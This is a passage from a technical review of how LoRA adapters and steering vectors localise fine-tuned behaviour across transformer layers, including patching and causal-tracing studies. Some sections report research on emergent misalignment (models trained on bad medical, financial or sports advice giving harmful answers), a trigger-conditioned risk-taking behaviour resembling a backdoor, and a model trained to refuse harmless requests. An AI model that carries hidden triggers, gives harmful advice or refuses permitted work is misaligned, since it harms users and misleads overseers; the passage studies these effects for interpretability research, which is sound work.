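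Wang and colleagues propose that the base model already represents the relevant concept and uses it in many tasks, so pushing the activations toward that concept is enough to change the answers in all of them. The readable safety vectors support this learned-structure explanation for the risk task.

### Vectors from different seeds

They also trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA, and these worked on the test questions. For a fixed function, vectors trained at the same layer from five seeds had low cosine similarity with one another, so the choice of layer did not determine which vector to add.

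The low similarity may exaggerate how much the learned changes differed. Each vector started as a random vector of length 1, and the training used no weight decay to shrink it. If two seeds learned the same change, of length 0.5, the cosine between their final vectors would still be only about 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, because their starting vectors would be nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the starting vectors before comparing would show how much of the difference came from training. The comparison also involves only steering vectors, so it doesn't show how similar the LoRA adapters were across seeds.

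A fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. In a fourth task, the model learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers added the same vector whether or not the trigger was present, and the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on new examples, though neither the vector nor LoRA enabled it to report the trigger. The frozen layers must have made the behaviour conditional by responding differently to the vector depending on the prompt. When the researchers restored the base model's attention queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working. Training a single layer can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour even when other layers do much of the computation.

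### Emergent misalignment from one layer

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful dataset, such as insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a single rank-1 adapter can cause it. They placed the adapter on the MLP down-projection of layer 24 in a 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. At rank 1, B is a single column, so the adapter always adds the same vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the input.

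This model gave misaligned answers to general questions 9.5% of the time after training on dangerous sports advice, 16% after bad medical advice and 21.5% after risky financial advice. With full fine-tuning, the same model gave them up to 36% of the time. The rank-1 result required a higher learning rate and a larger LoRA scale than the researchers usually used. Without those changes, the model might have seemed unable to learn the behaviour at layer 24.

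Other researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, on insecure code, using an adapter in a single layer each time. They tested four layers at ranks 4 and 32. Adapters at layers 21 and 41 produced strong misalignment, while those at layer 31 produced less and those at layer 51 almost none. Misalignment was generally stronger at rank 32. Every adapter also made the model less coherent, especially at layer 21, where training sometimes led the model to write code in reply to ordinary questions.

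The weak result at layer 51 could mean that too few layers remained above it to turn the update into misaligned answers. The training settings could also explain it, since the researchers did not report varying the learning rate or repeating the runs with other seeds. The same uncertainty applies to the dip at layer 31, between two layers that worked well.

They also averaged the changes each rank-32 adapter made to the activations and used the averages as steering vectors. To produce similar misalignment in the original model, they had to multiply the vectors by 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41, and the answers were less coherent than those the adapters produced. The layer-51 adapter changed activations in a consistent direction too, but steering with its vector did not appear to cause misalignment, so a consistent direction is not enough to show that an adapter has learned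 the behaviour.

### What follows when several layers each suffice

If adapters at layers 21 and 41 can each produce misalignment alone, neither layer is the only place where the model can learn it. A successful adapter at layer 21 therefore provides little information about a model that learned the same behaviour in another way.

The layers where training alone is enough to change behaviour may also do different things. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 14.3% before training and 42.9% with vectors in all 28 layers. With a single vector, it was between 35.1% and 40.1% for 25 of the layers.

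A single vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, about half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the base model about 75% of the last-layer gain. Layers 23 and 24 gained much less than the rest, which the researchers traced to how the vectors passed through a normalisation step in layer 25. Training a single layer can therefore succeed through a useful shortcut or fail because of a nearby detail of the architecture.

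The researchers also tracked each vector's effect through later layers. At each later layer, the effect was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, which they take as evidence that different layers rely on different mechanisms. But at the output, the effects of vectors from every layer except the last were similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

When any of several layers could produce a change in behaviour, the optimiser can influence how the change is divided between them. Suppose a behaviour needs a total effect of 1, which a weight in layer 21 or a weight in layer 41 could supply alone. Moving the layer 21 weight by one unit has an effect of 2, and moving the layer 41 weight by one unit has an effect of 1. The table shows what happens if both weights start at zero and training minimises the squared error in small steps.

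| Training | Layer 21 moves by | Layer 41 moves by | Share of the effect from layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21 only | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| Layer 41 only | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Both, plain gradient descent | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Both, Adam | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% |

All four models behave identically. In the model trained with plain gradient descent, the weights in layer 21 change twice as much as those in layer 41, while in the model trained with Adam the two layers change equally. Undoing the change in layer 41 would remove a fifth of the effect in the gradient descent model and a third in the Adam model. It would remove the whole effect in one of the remaining models and none in the other. The base model's learned structure also matters in this example, because it gives a change in layer 21 twice the effect of an equal change in layer 41.

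### When the optimiser determines which layers suffice

The optimiser can also affect which layers work alone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant-Layer ZO*, trained one layer at a time using zeroth-order optimisation, which doesn't calculate gradients. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

estimated gradient = [(loss at θ + εz) − (loss at θ − εz)] / 2ε × z

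Here θ stands for the weights, z is the random direction and ε is the size of the test movement. In LLaMA2-7B, training layer 1 alone gave an average score of 72.4 across nine tasks, compared with 71.9 for training every layer this way and 51.3 for the untrained model. Training most other layers alone improved the score little. On one pronoun task, training layer 1 gave 64.4%, while training layer 0 gave 37.5%, barely above the untrained model's 36.5%.

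When the researchers repeated the comparison with ordinary gradients, training most layers individually clearly improved performance, and no layer was consistently best. A sweep with only the zeroth-order method would have made layer 1 look like almost the only place where the model could learn these tasks. These experiments trained all the weights in a layer, but zeroth-order LoRA also performed as well on layer 1 alone as on the whole model.

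In Qwen3-8B, the dominant layer was layer 6, where Zhang and colleagues found the largest expected adapter gradient. Both groups connect this layer with a few channels that carry very large activations. Those channels form during pre-training, so the layer's dominance results from both learned structure and the optimiser. With ordinary gradients, the same structure did not stop other layers from learning.

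Yu and colleagues tried larger test movements (a larger ε) in several weaker layers, but this did not close the gap. However, the update formula divides by ε, so when the movements are small, increasing ε barely changes the size of the update. They used the same update settings for every layer in the sweep. A higher learning rate in the weaker layers would better test whether those layers could learn.

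They also compared training a single layer with keeping only one layer's changes after training the whole model. For the second test, they took models in which zeroth-order optimisation had updated every layer, kept the changes in one layer and restored the others to their original weights. The best layer to keep varied by task and could differ from the layer that did best when trained alone. This test is an imperfect measure of where unrestricted training puts a behaviour change, because the kept layer's update may have depended on changes in the others. Still, the difference shows that a sweep of single-layer runs can't replace examining the fully trained model.

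The training data can also influence where the change appears when adapter placement does not restrict it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) added a steering vector to a range of layers in a teacher model, trained a student on the teacher's outputs, and measured how closely the change in the student's activations matched the vector at each layer. When the teacher's steering started at a later layer, the best match in the student moved later too. A general tendency of training to favour late layers would not explain this shift, because that tendency would not depend on where the teacher was steered. But the match only measures the direction of the change in activations, and does not identify which layers' weights produced it.

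## Whether a measured location predicts where to train

If learned structure determines where a behaviour appears in a model, then measuring that location should tell a trainer where to put adapters.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, gave an early reason for doubt. They studied how GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, stores facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. To find where the model carries a fact, they used causal tracing, which has three steps:

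1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved outputs of a few layers at one token, and see how much of the answer's probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the restored outputs bring back:

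tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

For the Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring some layers in the noisy run raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5, because that recovers half of the lost probability. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time and, for each layer, kept the largest effect across all tokens.

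They then tried to overwrite 652 facts with false ones, editing one layer at a time at nine depths. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to the MLP down-projection of the chosen layer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. They then used regression to see what predicted the score.

| Predictor of edit success | Variance explained |
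|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's high success rate partly explains this result. Its average score was above 96% at every tested depth except the last layer, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five with a limit on how far any weight could move, and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing had much more variation to explain. It still added at most 3.2%. The clearest positive relationship came from fine-tuning the model to give the right answer despite a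 noisy subject, a goal that closely resembles the tracing procedure.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers supply. Later work on fine-tuning is consistent with this idea, since adapters or steering vectors at many depths could each produce the same behaviour in the single-layer experiments described earlier. A trace can therefore correctly locate a fact in the base model without helping to choose which layer to edit.

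Some layers were generally better to edit than others. Always editing an early-to-middle MLP worked better than choosing the layer by tracing each fact, and knowing an individual fact's location gave almost no further help in choosing a layer.

Causal tracing measures computation the base model already performs, whereas a depth profile measures what training changed. The results for facts therefore don't show whether depth profiles can guide training.

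### Similar profiles and opposite recommendations

Two studies from 2026 found that fine-tuning changed the last layers most, but they recommend training different parts of the model.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models. In OLMo2-32B, the linear CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Weight changes followed a similar pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

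They then divided each model into fifths and trained LoRA adapters in selected fifths, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On the GSM8K word problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with adapters in the second fifth from the input and 28% with adapters in every layer. The abstract reports a gain of up to 10.2%, which matches neither the difference of 9.5 percentage points nor the relative gain of 34%. The paper also calls this fifth "upper-middle", although its notation puts it below the midpoint.

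The best segments were different in the larger models. The middle three fifths worked best in OLMo2-13B (30%, compared with 27% for all layers), and the second and third fifths worked best in OLMo2-32B (32% compared with 29%). Choosing the best of several placements after seeing their scores tends to exaggerate the advantage, so these three-point gains are weak evidence. The poor results at the two ends are more consistent. Training only the first fifth gave 22% in the 13B model, and training only the last fifth of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

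Zhao and colleagues argue that middle-block tuning follows from the depth profile. In their account, the last layers change so readily that new information overwrites old, while the stable middle layers can combine the two. But the early layers were at least as stable as the middle ones, and training them worked badly. Change increased toward the output, while accuracy rose and then fell as the trained block moved in that direction. Choosing the layers that changed most or least would therefore have missed the middle, and the researchers had to test different placements to find it.

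A finer test in OLMo2-13B, on a dataset about toxic language, also fits poorly with the recommended range of 20% to 80% of the way through the stack. The test involved training one tenth of the layers at a time. Training the fifth tenth gave the best accuracy, 47.7%, but training the first tenth, which is outside the range, gave higher accuracy (45.0%) than training the eighth, which is inside it (42.2%).

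Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, studied hyperfitting, which means training a model on a small dataset (here, 2,000 samples for 260 passes) until its training loss is almost zero. As expected from overfitting, this made the models much worse at predicting new text, but it also made the text they generated less repetitive. In TinyLlama, a 22-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters, hyperfitting cut the share of repeated two-token sequences from 59.2% to 14.0% when the model always chose its most likely next token.

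In TinyLlama, the distance between the original and hyperfitted activations rose from 22.0 at layer 21 to 81.6 at layer 22. The activations at layer 22 also varied along many more directions than before. Li and colleagues concluded that the last part of the model produces the effect, and tested "Late-Stage LoRA", which puts adapters only in the last five layers.

One of their main measures is top-1 agreement, the share of steps at which the tuned and original models have the same most likely token. In TinyLlama it was 51.7% with late adapters and 52.3% with adapters in all layers. Both versions therefore differed from the original model about equally often, though possibly at different steps and with different tokens. Top-1 agreement does not measure quality. The measures of diversity and repetition are more informative. Each cell below gives the result for the last five layers, then for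 all layers.

| Model | Distinct tokens, as a share of all tokens | Repeated two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 46.9% / 50.8% | 34.5% / 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.1% / 57.5% | 21.3% / 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.8% / 55.9% | 24.2% / 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% / 63.4% | 21.6% / 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.7% / 68.4% | 18.2% / 16.6% |

The standard errors are about two percentage points, so none of these differences is clear. In all five models, the late adapters did about as well as a full set with several times as many parameters. For a sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports late-adapter results that match those for Qwen2.5-1.5B almost exactly on four measures. That could be a copying error, so the table omits the sixth model.

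These results show that training adapters in the last five layers is sufficient, but not that the profile identified the best place to train, because Li and colleagues did not try adapters in the early or middle layers. The first five layers might have worked as well.

The two recommendations therefore don't contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on new mathematics problems, while Li and colleagues measured how varied the model's text was after training to near-zero loss. Changing the order of the likely next tokens may need only the last few layers, but solving a problem may require changing intermediate steps in earlier layers, which adapters in later layers can't do. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require training the same model on both tasks with equal-sized adapters at every depth.

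The studies show that a late peak isn't enough to choose where to train. Zhao and colleagues found a late peak on a task where training the last fifth of the layers worked poorly, and Li and colleagues found one on a task where training the last five layers was sufficient. Billa found the same rise toward the output in nearly all his ordinary training runs, so a trainer who followed it would put adapters in the last layers for almost any task.

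### Speech sounds as a guide to adapter placement

A measurement more closely related to the task might better predict where to train. Dysarthria impairs control of the muscles used in speech, and speech-recognition models often transcribe dysarthric speech badly. Muthu and colleagues measured how well a probe could identify speech sounds (phonemes) at each layer of the recognition model Whisper-small. The probe's error fell steeply up to layer 6 of 12 and then levelled off, so they recommended placing adapters in the middle layers.

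*Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (Muller and Roberts, 2026) tested this reasoning on two models, Whisper-small and Qwen3-ASR, and two collections of recordings, one of Mandarin sentences and one of single English words. Muller and Roberts froze each model and trained a small network on each layer's activations to identify the phonemes. In all four combinations of model and collection, the error was lowest between 83% and 92% of the way up the encoder, the part of the model that processes the audio. They could not reproduce the levelling-off at layer 6.

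They then put rank-64 adapters in the lower, middle or upper third of the encoder, or in all of it, and tested the models on speakers who were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of characters the models got wrong, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

| Model and recordings | No training | Lower | Middle | Upper | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, Mandarin | 32.06 | 35.52 | 30.71 | 29.88 | 31.19 |
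| Qwen3-ASR, English | 41.95 | 51.85 | 36.62 | 34.41 | 32.75 |
| Whisper-small, Mandarin | 77.57 | 56.28 | 55.16 | 56.95 | 53.56 |
| Whisper-small, English | 59.09 | 51.34 | 45.95 | 44.42 | 40.41 |

Muller and Roberts tried three rules for choosing a placement from the phoneme profile. The first, training where the probe's error fell fastest, would select the lower third of Qwen3-ASR on Mandarin, which was the worst choice. The second, training where the error stopped improving, would select the upper third of Whisper-small, which was the worst choice on Mandarin. The third, training where the average error was lowest, would always select the upper third, which was the best of the four placements in only one row.

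That last count somewhat understates how well the profile predicted where to train. A profile can't indicate that every layer should be trained, and the adapters in all layers had three times as many parameters as those in one third. Among the three equal-sized placements, the upper third had the lowest error in three of the four rows. But always training the upper third would have worked equally well without measuring phonemes. The profiles were too similar to explain why the best placement varied, much as tracing individual facts added little to a fixed choice of layer.

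The amount of change in the output was also a poor guide to where to train. With middle adapters, Qwen3-ASR transcribed 22.6% of the Mandarin recordings exactly as the untrained model did, compared with 2.4% with upper adapters. Muller and Roberts interpret this as evidence that the upper third matters most. Yet the two placements differed by less than one percentage point in error, so most of the extra changes made by the upper adapters brought little overall benefit.

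### How three seeds changed the result

An earlier version of the speech study used one training run per placement. In Qwen3-ASR on Mandarin, the upper third of layers beat the middle third by 1.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 2.27). The interval accounted for which speakers were in the test set, but not for chance differences between training runs.

When Muller and Roberts retrained each placement with three seeds, the upper third was ahead in every run, by 0.26, 1.43 and 0.81 points. Its average lead fell to 0.83 points. The new interval, which covered both speakers and seeds, ran from 2.06 points in favour of the upper third to 1.86 in favour of the middle, so they could no longer rule out that the middle was as good or better.

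The advantage of placing adapters in the upper third rather than in all layers was more stable across seeds, at 1.31 points with an interval from 0.25 to 2.16. But the advantage depends on how the test speakers are weighted. One of the six speakers did better with adapters in all layers, and giving every speaker equal weight reduced the advantage to 0.98 points, with an interval that included zero. The interval also included zero in both comparisons with equal parameter counts. Raising the rank did not clearly help either placement, so the size of the adapters probably doesn't explain the result.

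The evidence that the two models differ is stronger. On Mandarin, Qwen3-ASR did better with upper adapters than with adapters in all layers, while Whisper-small did better with adapters in all layers. The effect of using upper adapters instead of adapters in all layers differed between the models by 4.71 points, with an interval from 2.89 to 6.17, and the difference went in the same direction for all six speakers. Muller and Roberts acknowledge that they made this their main comparison only after seeing earlier results. On English, both models had their lowest error with adapters in all layers, so the difference between models, even if reliable, may be specific to one set of recordings.

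These differences don't establish that the models' learned structure determined the best placement. Whisper-small began with more than twice the error of Qwen3-ASR on Mandarin, so it had more to learn. The researchers also used the same learning rate for every placement. On English, training the lower third of Qwen3-ASR raised the error by 9.90 points, and a smaller learning rate might have avoided some of that increase.

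Muller and Roberts recommend choosing a placement by running short training trials on the model and data in question. Their correction suggests repeating each trial with several seeds when the differences between placements are only a point or two.

### Measuring how much error a layer can correct

Layer Cards, a diagnostic proposed by Xu and colleagues, offer a more direct way to choose which layers to train. The theory behind them uses the projected residual, the activation energy and the coupling between layers. A simplified case with squared error shows why each could matter.

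Let e be the list of errors that the base model makes on the training examples. Suppose that a small adapter in layer ℓ changes the model's outputs by J(ℓ)u, where u holds the adapter's parameters and J(ℓ) describes how the outputs respond to them. The remaining loss is:

‖e − J(ℓ)u‖²

The best possible u removes the projected residual, which is the part of e that lies among the output changes this layer can produce. A layer with a large projected residual could correct much of the error, regardless of how much its activations change in an ordinary training run.

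Activation energy is the size of the inputs that reach the adapter. If the inputs were ten times smaller, the layer could still correct the same errors, but its weights would have to move ten times as far with gradients ten times smaller. A layer could therefore have a large projected residual and still learn little in a short run.

Coupling is the overlap between what different layers can correct. Suppose the model makes two errors, of size 3 and 4, so the total squared error is 25. Layer 5 can correct only the first error, and layers 20 and 25 can correct only the second.

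| Layers trained | Squared error removed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 25 | 16 |
| 20 and 25 | 16 |
| 5 and 20 | 25 |

Layers 20 and 25 have the highest individual scores, but training both is no better than training one of them. The best pair includes layer 5, even though it has the lowest score. Choosing the layers with the highest scores can therefore give a poor placement even when every score is correct.

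These quantities depend on the errors that training has to reduce, unlike a phoneme profile or a causal trace. Gradient scores also depend on those errors, and they worked well when Sehanobish and Lovering used them to choose individual entries of B. A measurement seems most likely to predict where to train when it uses the new task's own loss. The best location also depended on the task in Ramnauth and Scassellati's five-objective study, where early adapters were best for learning word meanings and worst for learning facts.

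The evidence so far suggests that the late peak in activation change is mostly a general result of training and of how changes accumulate through the layers. The differences in which layers train best are better evidence for learned structure, because they vary with the task and the model. Gradient scores can't separate the two explanations, since a gradient depends on both what a layer can correct and the size of its inputs. The projected residual does not depend on the optimiser. If it still predicted the best layers after researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each one, that would support learned structure as the explanation. If tuning made the layers perform equally well, the original differences would have been an optimisation effect.

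## Swapping parts between the base and the tuned model

Researchers can swap parts between a tuned model and its base to find out which parts produce a behaviour. Training one layer at a time instead shows where a model could learn the behaviour. Swapping is possible because a LoRA-tuned model and its base share an architecture, so every layer, attention head and activation in one has a counterpart in the other.

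### Inserting tuned parts and restoring base parts

Inserting a part of the tuned model into the base model tests whether that part is sufficient for the behaviour. Restoring the base version of a part in the tuned model tests whether the tuned version is necessary for the behaviour. The same part can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose fine-tuning makes layers 10 and 18 each add 3 units to the residual stream in a direction that marks symptoms as minor. A later, frozen layer produces bad advice once the total in that direction reaches a threshold.

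| Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Total | Bad advice, threshold 2 | Bad advice, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0 | No | No |
| Tuned | Base | 3 | Yes | No |
| Base | Tuned | 3 | Yes | No |
| Tuned | Tuned | 6 | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 2, either layer is enough to produce the bad advice. Restoring one layer in the tuned model leaves a total of 3, so the bad advice continues. Someone who restored one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters, although restoring both stops the behaviour. Inserting either layer alone into the base model would show that it matters. With a threshold of 5, insertion is the misleading test, because neither layer produces bad advice alone, but restoring either one stops it.

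*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares these cases to OR and AND gates. Its real-world examples are backup attention heads that do the same job in parallel, and heads that depend on an earlier head's output.

The weight updates are the same in both threshold columns and only the frozen later layer differs, so the result of a swap depends on the base model's computation as well as on what training changed. A yes-or-no count misses the drop from 6 to 3, which a finer measure, such as the probability of the bad answer, might detect.

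Swaps can also break a model, because its layers then receive activations from parts they were not trained with. If a behaviour disappears because the text has become incoherent, the result is weak evidence of where that behaviour is located. Researchers therefore check that the text is still coherent and compare the effect of swapping their chosen parts with that of swapping random ones.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

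Fine-tuning could produce a behaviour by changing how a model processes the prompt or how it picks words as it writes the answer. Loos and Eberle (2026) separated these possibilities in *KV-Cache Patching*. For each token, attention in each layer computes a key, which affects how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which holds the information they read from it. The model stores both in its KV cache. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache.

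Loos and Eberle copied the tuned model's cache into the base model, which then generated an answer with its own weights. They also copied the base model's cache into the tuned model. They swapped the cache for every prompt token except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and each answer token as it was generated. Each swap covered all layers, so the method locates a behaviour by token position, not by layer.

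The experiments used rank-32 adapters on all the linear matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, with a separate copy of each model trained for each of 12 behaviours. Every test used 20 sampled answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts.

| Behaviours | Tuned cache in the base model | Base cache in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step | Behaviour mostly appears | Behaviour mostly disappears |
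| Dispositions: misalignment from medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false geography claims | Behaviour often appears once the swap includes the whole prompt or the answer | Behaviour mostly disappears |
| Capabilities: extracting JSON records, parsing sentences into labelled trees, converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling to pronunciation | Behaviour does not appear, except partly for pronunciation | Behaviour mostly survives |

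In Qwen2.5, for example, the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. Lowercase writing in Qwen2.5 transferred only about half the time. The tuned Llama model still reasoned step by step with the base model's cache, but the base model already did this fairly often.

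Most swaps left the text coherent. The main exception was sentence parsing, where the tuned models fell into repetitive loops in 17% to 41% of answers when they used the base cache throughout. The drop in parsing accuracy may be due more to this looping than to the loss of a specific skill.

A cache can carry a capability if researchers train it for that purpose. Loos and Eberle cite work in which trained caches matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Their own result shows only that ordinary LoRA training did not put these capabilities in the cache.

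### System prompts and chat templates

To find which tokens mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the swapped cache one token at a time. At each point they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified base and tuned models:

proximity = D_base / (D_base + D_tuned)

D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A proximity of 0 means the predictions match the base model's, and 1 means they match the tuned model's. A value of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the predictions could lie halfway between the two or have moved equally far from both.

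In Qwen2.5, much of the shift toward the tuned model came from the system prompt, the fixed text that opens each conversation. This was true of German, lowercase writing, step-by-step reasoning, and misalignment from sports and financial advice. The shift was greatest at the tokens of the model's name and at chat-template tokens, the markers that separate speakers' turns. The user's words usually added little, but the template tokens just before the answer added more, especially the last one. This late shift was largest for the dispositions.

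Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests. For conventions and dispositions, inserting the tuned model's cache up to the end of the user's message brought proximity to only 0.02 to 0.17. Almost all of the shift came from the few template tokens after the message.

A token can't attend to later tokens, so the cache for a fixed system prompt at the start of the context is the same whatever the user asks. Changing this cache is therefore like adding a constant instruction, which could be enough to make a model answer in German but can't supply the contents of a particular JSON record.

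Loos and Eberle point out that the influential tokens were identical in every training example, and suggest that fine-tuning writes behaviour into positions that appear consistently. The optimiser could cause this, since identical tokens may give more consistent gradients, whose updates add up. But they also cite evidence that aligned chat models already anchor safety decisions at template tokens, which would favour an explanation based on structure the model had already learned. Training with varied templates would help distinguish these explanations.

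In one study they cite, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced a misaligned model's residual stream at the prompt tokens with the base model's. Replacing it in earlier layers reduced misalignment the most.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

Copying a part's activations from the tuned model into the base model can reproduce a behaviour even if training never changed that part's weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 5, which now adds 1 unit to the residual stream. A frozen attention head in layer 15 responds to this signal by adding 4 more, and the behaviour needs at least 4. Copying the head's output into the base model produces the behaviour, but copying its weights does nothing because they are the same in both models. Copying layer 5's weights also produces the behaviour, because the base model's own head then adds its 4 units, for a total of 5.

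Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, used this difference to separate the source of a behaviour from the components that pass it on. They compared base Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. These were not LoRA models, and the versions differ in far more than one behaviour. The researchers focused on six instructions, such as to answer entirely in capital letters, and worked in three steps:

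1. They ran the instruction-tuned model with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference in its residual stream to get a direction.
2. They added this direction to the base model at different layers, and kept the layer where it best restored instruction following.
3. They copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron into the base model, and measured how much closer the residual stream at that layer came to the direction.

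The score for each component is:

restoration = (patched similarity − base similarity) / (tuned similarity − base similarity)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned one and 0.3 after the swap, the swapped component closes a quarter of the gap.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, on the capital-letters task, copying activations identified mainly middle-layer attention heads and nearby neurons, while copying weights identified neurons in much earlier layers. The two sets overlapped little. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. The early neurons did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons supply the signal and the heads collect and route it.

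They also traced which earlier neurons fed the 20 most important heads. Across the six tasks, the neurons traced for each head overlapped with the weight-patching set by 35% on average in the smallest model. This supports the proposed route, although some overlap is expected because both methods depend on the same weight differences.

Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours in the smallest model. A gradient-based estimate took six seconds and found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons identified by the exact test. In the two larger models it found only about half, so neuron-level maps based on the estimate are less certain for those models.

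The design may also understate the role of attention and of later layers. The researchers copied only each head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same key and value weights. A head's measured effect therefore left out any change that training made to keys and values. And if training made a late neuron respond to a new signal from an early one, copying the late neuron alone would not reveal the change, because the base model doesn't produce that signal.

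The equivalent test in a LoRA model is to switch on one layer's adapters and leave the others off, or to switch off one layer's adapters and leave the others on. Yu and colleagues did the first kind of test with full weight updates, keeping only a single layer's changes. These swaps locate the changed weights by depth, which a KV-cache swap across all layers can't do.

### What an MLP share means when only attention has adapters

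The difference between source and relay is especially important in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, which used adapters only on the query, key and value projections of Qwen2.5-0.5B. It measured how intervening on the output of each attention block and each MLP changed the probability of the LoRA model's top token. The MLPs, which had no adapters, accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, and attention accounted for 41.6%.

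Training left the MLP weights in this model unchanged, so the MLP share can't mean that LoRA stored more in the MLPs. At most, it shows how much of the effect passes through them, since the adapted attention blocks change the residual stream that the MLPs take as input.

An appendix gives reason to doubt even that reading of the 58.4%. The MLPs already accounted for 56% to 60% of the effect in the base model without adapters.

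To isolate LoRA's effect, the researchers also recorded each block's output with the adapters disabled, then inserted these outputs into the adapted model one at a time.

| Dataset | MLP share in the base model | MLP share when restoring base outputs in the LoRA model |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Code | 60.0% | 63.8% |
| Dialogue | 56.2% | 62.5% |

This is better evidence that the MLPs pass on much of the adapters' effect. The rise of about four to six points is harder to interpret. Restoring a base output in the base model changes nothing, so the figures in the first column must come from a different intervention. That difference in method could account for part of the gap.

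The depth findings have a similar problem. The early layers 0 to 2 mattered on every dataset, but the ranking of layers in the LoRA model largely matched a ranking from the base model alone. With the original adapter settings, the rank correlation was 0.63, and the two rankings shared five of their top seven layers. In four other adapter configurations, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.89. Early layers are important to almost everything this model predicts, so disrupting them would lower the probability of the top token whether or not LoRA had changed them.

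The researchers tested the adapters themselves by switching off the adapter on one projection at a time and keeping the other two. The value projection accounted for about 46% of the summed effect within attention, and the query and key projections accounted for about 27% each. This suggests that the updates acted more by changing what information attention moves than by changing where it attends. The percentages do not rule out redundancy, because switching off one adapter can have little effect if another compensates.

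Knowing which layers matter most to the base model still had some practical value for placing adapters. When the researchers trained 12 of a model's 36 layers, choosing the most important ones gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.32, compared with 14.06 for the first 12 layers and 16.42 for a random choice. With 28 layers, however, the first 28 did better than the most important 28, at 6.55 against 6.97. This result is more favourable than the one from using causal tracing of individual facts to guide editing, but it concerns which layers the base model uses, not where unrestricted LoRA makes changes.

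### Attention heads in three misaligned models

If the same components matter in several separately tuned models, their location is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested for shared components in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, using three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations, with rank-32 adapters on attention and MLPs. On 168 questions outside the training topics, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

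For each model, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to get a direction. They copied the output of one attention head at a time into the base model and measured how far this moved the residual stream at layer 23 in that direction. Of the 368 candidate heads, they kept the five with the largest effect.

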